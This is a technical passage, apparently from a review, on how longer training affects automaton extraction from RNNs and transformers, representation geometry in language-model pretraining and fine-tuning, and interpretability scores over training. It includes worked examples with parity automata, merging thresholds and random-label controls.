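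In an RNN, two strings that lead to the same hidden state produce the same output after any shared continuation. A transformer instead keeps a separate vector for every position in the text. In each layer, attention takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions, and the result feeds into the next layer. The top vector at one position never feeds into the bottom layer at the next. When a language model generates text, the token it has just produced (a word or part of a word) becomes part of its input, but the vector used to predict that token does not.

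Suppose a transformer trained on parity has the same top vector after 1 and after 111. If we append a 0 to each string, the new position attends to one earlier symbol in the first case and three in the second. The attention averages can differ, so the network may give different answers for 10 and 1110. To guarantee the same answers for every continuation, everything that later positions can attend to would have to match in every layer, and the amount grows with every symbol. Merging top vectors therefore doesn't give a finite automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe note that transformers trained on parity generalize to somewhat longer strings but not to strings of any length.

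Their argument for why nearby vectors merge could still apply, because it depends on smoothness, not on recurrence.

### The test on modular subtraction

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96, holding out 60% of the number pairs, to look for such mergers. Every 250 passes through the data, they counted the distinct states in the hidden layer and in the attention matrix, which holds the weights between positions.

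The 9,216 pairs of numbers have only 96 answers, so the hidden layer could have merged many states, but it showed no clear merging. When they repeated the experiment with addition, the hidden-state count kept rising. The attention count rose and then fell on both tasks, much as the number of states had in their RNN. They saw the same pattern more faintly in the value matrix, which determines what information a position passes on, but not in the key matrix, which helps determine how much attention a position receives.

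A merger in the attention matrix means something different from a merger of automaton states. If the network always gave half its attention to each number, all 9,216 pairs would share one attention pattern but would still need 96 different answers. The network would read its input more uniformly, but it might not represent pairs with the same answer alike. The counts also depend on a hand-picked distance threshold, so they are weak evidence for merging in transformers.

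### Why pretraining seldom reaches zero error

Language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which they predict the next token across a very large body of text. Zero training error would mean predicting every token correctly, but ordinary text is not that predictable. If one word follows a phrase 60% of the time and another follows it the other 40%, the best prediction from that phrase alone is wrong 40% of the time and has a loss of 0.67.

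A model could predict better by memorizing the longer passage around each occurrence, but it usually trains on most passages only once or a few times. In a single pass through the data, the training loss on each batch measures how well the model predicts text it has not yet trained on.

Unpredictable text also keeps the gradients noisy. Even when the model predicts as well as possible, each example pushes the weights towards predicting the word that happened to come next. This resembles the label noise that moves weights along a zero-loss manifold, so a similar drift might occur in language models even without zero error. However, the theorems on label noise assume plain SGD, and language models are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it.

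### Dimension rises and falls while models are still learning

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden vectors, roughly how many numbers it takes to specify a point within the cloud they form. The estimate compares each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2^(−d), or half the time on a line and about 0.1% of the time in ten dimensions.

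They applied this to saved checkpoints of six models with 560 million to 7 billion weights. Averaged over layers, the intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later fell. Performance kept improving steadily as it fell, so the models were compressing while they were still learning.

Intrinsic dimension can behave differently from rank. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of one but extends in three directions. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) reports an intrinsic dimension of around ten in models whose vectors needed on the order of a thousand directions to capture 99% of their variance. Larger models needed proportionally more directions, but their intrinsic dimension hardly changed. In three Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, intrinsic dimension shifted abruptly near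 step 1,000, just as performance on language tasks began to improve.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of rank. They measured the effective rank of the last layer's vectors in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. Effective rank collapsed while the learning rate warmed up, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. The training loss fell almost continuously throughout.

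The process may have continued after the final fall, since the OLMo-2 7B model showed signs of another round of expansion and compression late in its training run of about 4 trillion tokens. In the 1B model, longer pretraining was associated with higher effective rank.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. The model learned frequent tokens before rare ones. Because it had fewer dimensions than tokens, it had to reuse directions, and the strongest directions grew fastest. Compression disappeared when they made all tokens equally common or gave the model enough dimensions. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the effective rank only rose and levelled off.

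This kind of compression can occur without states merging or variance shrinking in any direction. For example, if the variances along two directions grow from 2 and 1 to 20 and 2, the effective rank falls from 1.89 to 1.36. The late compression in Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network worked in a similar way.

A lower effective rank also doesn't mean that the strongest directions are enough to explain the model. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pythia-1B scored 83.8%. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions, it scored 22.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. When they removed only those ten, it scored 84.9%.

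*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a similar expansion and compression during pretraining, but with timing and size that vary by layer. It also finds that the middle and upper layers of one of its models have the most compact representations.

In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), effective rank fell in the early and late layers of a 28-layer language model and rose in its middle layers while the model's loss on time-series data was still falling. Averaging over layers would hide these opposite changes.

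Further training can either expand or compress the same model's representations, depending also on the training objective. In an 8-billion-weight model, Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Internal change after a task or a loss levels off

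Some studies more closely resemble Merrill and Tsilivis's experiment, where the network's answers had stopped changing. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tested models with about a billion weights on subject–verb agreement. OLMo-1B's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion training tokens, but its middle-layer activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

They used crosscoders, which describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, to see what was changing. In Pythia-1B, a feature that detected the word piece "ans", as in "vans", mattered more for agreement after 1 billion tokens than after 286 billion. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", mattered mainly at the later point. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that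 most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones appear later.

Neither finding shows that a model's representation is getting smaller. Bayazit and colleagues fixed the length of their feature list at 16,384 in advance, and a model can replace features without using fewer of them. Agreement is also only one skill, so the model could still have been learning a great deal about other text.

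Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied individual training samples whose loss had levelled off in OLMoE, a 7-billion-weight model. Each layer of OLMoE sends its input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the study compared the routes that different samples took through them. After the loss on a group of samples levelled off, samples from the same domain, such as mathematics, took increasingly similar routes. The change was largest in the early layers, while routes in the final layer became more varied. The similarity between mathematics and code routes showed no steady trend.

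They describe these samples as memorized, but their loss was far from zero. In one domain, they tested cut-offs between 1.5 and 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric mean). OLMoE also trained in nearly a single pass over its data, so it had little chance to memorize most samples through repetition.

The similarity of routes correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, but the correlation was based on at most ten checkpoints. Two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. As with the merged attention patterns, similar routes don't imply similar hidden vectors, because an expert can give different outputs for different inputs.

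### Repeated text and fine-tuning to near-zero loss

Repeating a small set of texts many times can bring a language model much closer to zero error, but it usually causes overfitting. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that standard language models, which predict text from left to right, gain little beyond a few passes. In its experiments, the usual weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising weight decay to 1.0 reduced a fitted measure of the harm from repetition by about 70%. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found that the damage was uneven and linked this to differences in how predictable tokens are.

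These results concern performance, not the geometry of hidden states. They matter for interpretability because overfitting changes the function a model computes. If the model's representations also became simpler as it overfit, the simpler representations would belong to a worse predictor.

Hyperfitting, a more extreme case, means fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small dataset until its training loss is close to zero. In *Beyond Temperature* (2026), Li, Ding and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 2,000 samples for 260 passes without weight decay. Its predictions on held-out text became much worse, but it repeated itself less when it generated text by always choosing the most probable token. The ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens rose from 0.40 to 0.68. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), which introduced the method, found that models kept most of their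 abilities on other language tasks.

Li, Ding and colleagues compared each layer before and after this training using the participation ratio, another soft count of directions. For variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. It is 4 for four equal variances and about 2.9 for variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1. The ratio fell slightly in TinyLlama's middle layers but rose by about 81 in the final layer.

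The final layer also expanded in three other models when the researchers used news articles, which are more formulaic than the fiction in their main experiment.

| Model | Change in final-layer participation ratio | Distinct-token ratio before | Distinct-token ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +64.8 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +51.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +37.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
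| Gemma-2-2B | +21.0 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

This expansion counts against the idea that fitting the training data almost perfectly always lowers the dimension of a network's states, but it doesn't rule out the tighter class clusters of neural collapse. For a language model, each possible next token is a class, and TinyLlama has 32,000 of them but only 2,048 dimensions in its hidden vectors. If the class means spread into more directions, the participation ratio could rise even as the vectors for each next token moved closer together. Checking this would require measuring the spread within each next-token class.

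The comparison also includes changes from before the loss neared zero. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the distinct-token ratio had nearly doubled by pass 20 and usually peaked between passes 80 and 140, long before training ended. The final layer may have expanded just as early and then stayed the same, or even contracted. Measurements at regular intervals after the loss neared zero would show whether it did. A second run with weight decay would also be useful, because Li, Ding and colleagues turned it off, and it is one of the main forces that could compress a network at that stage.

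## What longer training changes for someone extracting a simple model

Someone who extracts an automaton may want to predict the network's answers, describe how the network represents its states, or find out how training produced that representation. Longer training helps with some of these aims more than others, and an automaton that serves one can be useless for another.

### Prediction, representation and history

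An automaton used for prediction only has to give the same answers as the network, so redundant states do no harm. Longer training can still make a correct automaton easier to find. Merrill and Tsilivis needed fewer strings to find one at epoch 20 than at epoch 2. Both checkpoints had perfect accuracy, so the experiment showed that the encoding had become tidier, but not that the network had come to compute a simpler function.

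Redundant states are part of what someone studying representation is trying to understand. Merging them makes the network easier to describe, but the description then applies to the new encoding, not the old one.

Studying how a network's strategy developed requires a series of checkpoints. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. The review distinguishes work that explains how mechanisms form during training from work that uses changes between checkpoints to answer questions about the model itself. Merrill and Tsilivis suggested extracting automata at different checkpoints to see how a network's strategy changes. Training longer adds only late checkpoints, which may hold no trace of earlier stages. For example, Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network went through a stage where it had a complete tree of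 memorized answers, which nobody could have reconstructed from its final automaton. Saving checkpoints often in early training therefore helps more than training longer.

### What minimization can do without more training

Suppose the hidden states of a parity network form six clusters. Each cluster records whether the number of 1s so far is even (E) or odd (O), and how many 0s have followed the last 1 (labeled 0, 1 or 2). The label 2 means two or more 0s, or no 1 yet.

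| Cluster | Decision | Next cluster after 0 | Next cluster after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | reject | E1 | O0 |
| E1 | reject | E2 | O0 |
| E2 (start) | reject | E2 | O0 |
| O0 | accept | O1 | E0 |
| O1 | accept | O2 | E0 |
| O2 | accept | O2 | E0 |

Hopcroft's algorithm starts with the groups {E0, E1, E2} and {O0, O1, O2} and never splits them, as with the larger parity machines in the first section. The resulting two-state automaton gives the same answer as the six-state one for every string, and the network needed no further training.

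This network's hidden states encode how recently it read a 1. Minimization discarded that information because it is irrelevant to parity. Another parity network might instead encode whether the string began with 0 or 1. Both networks would minimize to the same two-state automaton, which doesn't show how they differ.

Further training might merge E1 with E2 and O1 with O2, leaving four clusters that record the parity and the latest symbol. Muškardin and colleagues get the same arrangement when they build a network directly from an automaton, with one cluster for each pair of state and symbol. A simple RNN can never reach two clusters for parity, however long it trains, so minimization is still needed to remove the remaining redundancy.

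Minimization works only on an automaton that already contains the right loops. Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from networks whose clusters each matched a single true state, and found that minimization reduced them to the correct ones. If extraction fails to find such clusters, minimization can't repair the result. Longer training may help extraction by making clusters easier to find.

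### How much the saving is worth

Each epoch of Merrill and Tsilivis's training covered 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, so the 18 epochs between their two checkpoints covered 180 million symbols. Their main extraction used 300 strings of ten symbols, or 3,000 symbols. The network labels these strings, and a user can generate as many as they want. Using ten times as many strings would take far less computation than the extra training.

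A larger sample slows merging, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of states. The largest possible tree from 300 strings has 1,111 states, which make about 617,000 pairs. Ten times as many states would make about 62 million pairs, which is still a modest computation.

The saving in data could matter more where suitable inputs are scarce or the alphabet is large. Two letters can form 1,024 strings of length ten, while 26 letters can form about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Merrill and Tsilivis tested only two-letter languages, so it is unknown whether longer training saves as much data on larger alphabets.

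### When the automaton describes a different network

Suppose a company uses the network from epoch 2, and an analyst trains a copy to epoch 20 to make it easier to interpret. The automaton extracted from the copy describes the copy. It may also predict the answers of the company's network, but the analyst has to test it on that network. Even if it predicted every answer correctly, that would not show that the two networks have similar hidden states.

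*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares language models trained in different ways to show the same unusual habit to the same degree. Interpretability scores varied widely with the training objective, and the ranking of the objectives mostly changed from one habit to another. How the researchers generated the training data also made a substantial difference. The models did not differ in training length, but the results show why an analyst cannot infer similar representations from similar answers.

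The simplest solution is to extract from the network in use, or to use the longer-trained network instead. Otherwise, the analyst can extract a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) from each network and compare the two exactly. If two DFAs with m and n states accept different languages, they disagree on some string shorter than m + n symbols.

No equally general test exists for comparing an automaton with a network. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud point out in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* that equivalence between an RNN and a DFA is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. The analyst therefore has to rely on test strings, and the result can depend on which strings are chosen.

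### Small automata and loose thresholds

Suppose hidden states in the same cluster of the six-cluster network lie within 0.01 of one another. E1 and E2 are 0.1 apart, and E0 is 0.4 from both. The odd clusters have the same spacing, and every even state is at least 1 away from every odd state. The number of states in the extracted automaton depends on how close two hidden states must be to merge.

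| Merge states closer than | States before minimization | States after minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

All three automata classify every string correctly, so a count means little without its threshold.

Using several thresholds also shows what training has changed. If longer training brought E1 and E2 to within 0.01 of each other, and did the same for O1 and O2, the count at 0.05 would fall from six to four. The counts at 0.2 and 0.6 would stay the same, so an analyst who tried only 0.2 would miss the mergers.

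A loose threshold can also produce a wrong automaton in languages where one class contains several automaton states, as it did for Merrill and Tsilivis on (ab)*. Comparing the automaton's answers with the network's usually exposes this error.

An automaton can also be too small because the search stopped early. One language that Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested contains the strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. Its minimal DFA has 32 states, one for each pattern of the last five symbols. When they searched for an automaton to match an LSTM trained on this language, the search reached its ten-second limit and returned one with 28 states. The LSTM classified 99% of strings correctly, but the automaton's classifications matched the LSTM's on only 68%.

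### Choosing strings for the comparison

Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared their automata with the networks on every string of up to 15 symbols, or up to 10 for three-letter alphabets, the same maximum lengths as in the networks' training data. This test cannot detect errors that appear only on longer strings. Such errors can be severe. Howe's linear RNNs, for example, solved parity at their training length but did no better than chance on much longer strings.

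Longer random strings can miss errors too. For example, a network might accept every string over a and b except those with 20 a's in a row, while the extracted automaton accepts everything. The two agree on all strings of up to 19 symbols. A random string of 50 symbols has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of containing such a run, so 1,000 of these strings have only about a 1.5% chance of exposing the difference. The test set should therefore include strings with long repetitions, as well as strings much longer than those used for extraction.

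When a language contains few of the possible strings, a useful comparison also reports errors separately for accepted and rejected strings. For example, only eight of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols belong to (ab)*, so an automaton that rejects everything would be right on 99.99% of them. In one of Wickramasinghe and colleagues' cases, an LSTM reached 93% accuracy although only 1% of the strings it accepted were in the language.

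### A control with random labels

A falling state count does not by itself show that a network has found a rule, because states can also merge when the labels are random. Suppose an analyst randomly labels each of the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols and trains a network until it fits them all. The ten-symbol strings have no continuations in the data, so any two with the same label could share a state. Two nine-symbol strings could share a state if they have the same label and their corresponding continuations do too, which happens by chance one time in eight.

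There are 255 strings of up to seven symbols. Each has at least 15 labels to match, counting its own and those of the longer strings that begin with it, so almost all of them need separate states. An automaton that fits the random labels therefore needs roughly 250 states or more, but possibly far fewer than 2,047. The number of states could drop from 2,047 to a few hundred without any rule, but it could not drop to a few dozen if the network still fits every label.

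The random-label control is most useful when it has the same architecture, initial weights and training time as the main experiment. If the count also keeps falling after zero error in networks trained on random labels, the analyst can compare the two curves to see how much of the compression depends on the task. Mehendale and Chopra used random labels this way for their counts of directions.

### Hidden-state distances compared with answers

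State merging and k-means build the automaton from distances or angles between hidden states, whereas L* builds it from the network's outputs. Weiss and colleagues, who use L*, use hidden states only to search for strings on which the automaton and the network disagree.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep this division but simplify the search. They start with all hidden states in one region. When two hidden states h₁ and h₂ in the same region need to be apart, they cut the region with a plane halfway between them. A hidden state h falls on the side of h₂ if

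(h₂ − h₁)·h > (h₂ − h₁)·(h₁ + h₂)/2.

This takes little arithmetic, whereas Weiss and colleagues train a classifier for each split. On an LSTM that had learned Tomita 3, extraction took 3.4 seconds with planes and 8.1 with classifiers. Many other extractions reached the ten-second limit with both methods.

The method produced an automaton that fully agreed with the network for 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs. It often needed more regions than the automaton had states. For the LSTM trained on Tomita 7, it used 12 regions to find a five-state automaton. Because the regions do not become states, dividing the hidden space inefficiently need not make the automaton larger.

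An automaton can also have the right number of states and still describe the wrong language. The automaton extracted from an LSTM trained on Tomita 5 (strings with an even number of each symbol) had the correct number of states, four, and agreed with the network on every test string. But the network was right on only 83%, so the error was in the network rather than the extraction. Its scores are about what one would expect if it accepted nearly every string of even length.

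Tighter merging of hidden states should therefore help some methods more than others. The effects in this table, except for the first row, are predictions that nobody seems to have tested by comparing checkpoints from after the network reached zero error.

| Method | Use of hidden states | Expected effect of merging |
|---|---|---|
| State merging | decides which states to join | fewer strings needed, as observed on the Tomita languages |
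| k-means | defines the states | fewer groups needed to separate the true states |
| L* with regions | guides the search for errors | fewer regions, same automaton |
| L* with random test strings | none | no effect |

A direct test would be to run the hyperplane method on the same network at epochs 2 and 20 and count the regions. If the final automaton also differed between the two epochs, longer training would have changed the network's answers as well as its encoding.

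Muškardin and colleagues' results suggest that the distance-based methods could be improved. Logistic regression, given the true automaton state for each hidden state, separated the states perfectly in 1,235 of their 1,350 networks, compared with 783 for k-means at its best setting. So in many networks the states were separable, but grouping by distance did not fully separate them. The hidden states of GRUs were the easiest to cluster and those of simple ReLU networks the hardest, perhaps because ReLU activations have no upper limit.

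Distance-based extraction is also sensitive to programming errors. Slimi and colleagues first reported an 82-state automaton for Tomita 7 that agreed with the network on 82% of strings. On a version of the Tomita languages with real numbers as symbols, agreement fell as low as 63%, and they attributed many of the errors to an insufficient sample. They later found mistakes in their merging and minimization code and in their network training, and none of these problems appeared in the corrected results. An unexpectedly large automaton is therefore a reason to test the extraction code on a network built by hand from a known automaton before drawing conclusions about training.

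### Building discrete states into training

A designer who wants a readable model need not wait for hidden states to merge. Umili and Capobianco, in *DeepDFA* (2024), train a recurrent network whose hidden state p is a list of probabilities, one for each state of an automaton. Reading the symbol x multiplies this list by a matrix of transition probabilities:

p_new = p_old·T_x, where T_x = softmax(θ_x/τ).

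The matrix θ_x contains trainable scores, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The lower the temperature τ, the more the probability concentrates on the highest score. For scores of 2 and 0, the first transition has a probability of 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.92 at τ = 0.82, and is almost certain at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, each state has a single next state for each symbol, so the network becomes a DFA.

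Umili and Capobianco start at a temperature of τ = 1 and lower it by 0.1% per epoch. They train for at most 200 epochs, so the temperature never falls below about 0.82. Most of the sharpening during training therefore probably happens because the scores grow, much as growing weights saturate tanh units. After training, they read off the automaton at a temperature close to zero and minimize it.

Training used strings of up to 30 symbols, and testing used strings of 90. The method found the exact automaton for all seven Tomita languages in each of five runs, even with 1% of the training labels flipped. It was also nearly perfectly accurate on random automata with 10 to 30 states. For one automaton with 20 states, the best results required allowing at least 70 states during training. Spare states seem to help the network learn, and minimization can remove them afterwards.

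For comparison, Umili and Capobianco trained ordinary recurrent networks and applied Weiss and colleagues' method. For Tomita 6, the extracted automata had 170.6 states on average, with a standard deviation of 374.7, while for the other six Tomita languages the method found the correct automaton. Four runs with the correct three states and one with 841 would give these figures. Because redundant hidden states do not enlarge an automaton extracted with L*, the large automaton probably came from a network that had not learned the language.

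DeepDFA's network and automaton match exactly, but the method can only replace a network already trained in the ordinary way, not explain it.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* trains a simple RNN with a penalty on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. It then clusters the hidden states and splits clusters whose transitions conflict. A small spectral norm keeps nearby hidden states close as the network reads more symbols. A penalty that is too strong would cause problems on tasks like parity, because the even and odd states would also move closer together over long strings.

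The researchers applied the method to word inflection, such as forming "runs" from "run", in 22 languages. Accuracy on new words ranged from 38% for Tagalog to 99% for Nyanja. The method outperformed a classical state-merging algorithm, which uses no neural network, in every language except Swahili. The researchers also designed a training objective to produce well-separated hidden states, but in a comparison on a few datasets, the resulting transducers were not clearly better than those from two simpler objectives.

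High accuracy did not guarantee a small model. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer had 280 states even after minimization, while one written by a human expert had 30, and both scored 86.5%. The two transducers may behave differently on some inputs, or they may produce the same output at different points in the input, a difference that this form of minimization does not remove.

Another option is to start training from a network that already has discrete states. Muškardin and colleagues built networks from known automata, added noise to the weights and then trained them. K-means with eight clusters per true state worked perfectly for 90 of these 95 networks (95%), compared with 58% of those trained from random weights. Part of the difference may come from selection, since they kept only networks with perfect accuracy among those built from automata, but accepted networks trained from random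 weights with at least 80%.

### Interpretability scores during training

For networks without an automaton to extract, researchers have scored how easily people or algorithms can interpret individual units or features. These scores do not improve steadily with training.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports scores for image classifiers trained for 400 epochs. The scores changed mostly in the first 100 epochs. Longer training generally left less redundancy between units. This resembles implicit merging, but units can become less redundant without hidden states doing so, and vice versa. For example, if two units always have the same value, changing one to respond to something else removes that redundancy and may increase the number of distinct hidden states.

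Longer training may also make a network's units harder to interpret. When researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 100 epochs, an automated interpretability score for its units rose sharply in the first epoch and then fell for the rest of training, while accuracy improved. They suggested that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaced them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. The score fell while the network was still learning, so this result does not show what happens after zero error.

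Part of a good score may not come from training. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compares the interpretability of single units with that of clusters of activity across many units. The difference was already present in an untrained network, though training changed what the features responded to, from low-level properties such as colour to image labels. Someone who measures only the final checkpoint could mistake the original difference for a result of training.

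*Network Dissection* (2017) followed an image classifier over 2.4 million training steps and found no evidence that units moved from one category of concept to another. It also found that batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, made units much less interpretable. It suggests that batch normalization lets a network rotate its representation, so that a concept no longer lines up with a single unit. A pure rotation doesn't change the distances or angles between hidden states, so state merging would find the same automaton before and after the rotation, even if every unit became uninterpretable.

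In language models, the effect of longer training can be hard to separate from the effect of changes in the training procedure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tracked a loss that measures how far concepts are from being independent in an 8-billion-weight model designed to represent named concepts. The loss was near zero for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply. In the same period, the training task became harder because more of the text was masked, and the model received less help from correct concept values. A run that kept both settings constant would show whether longer training alone makes the concepts less independent.
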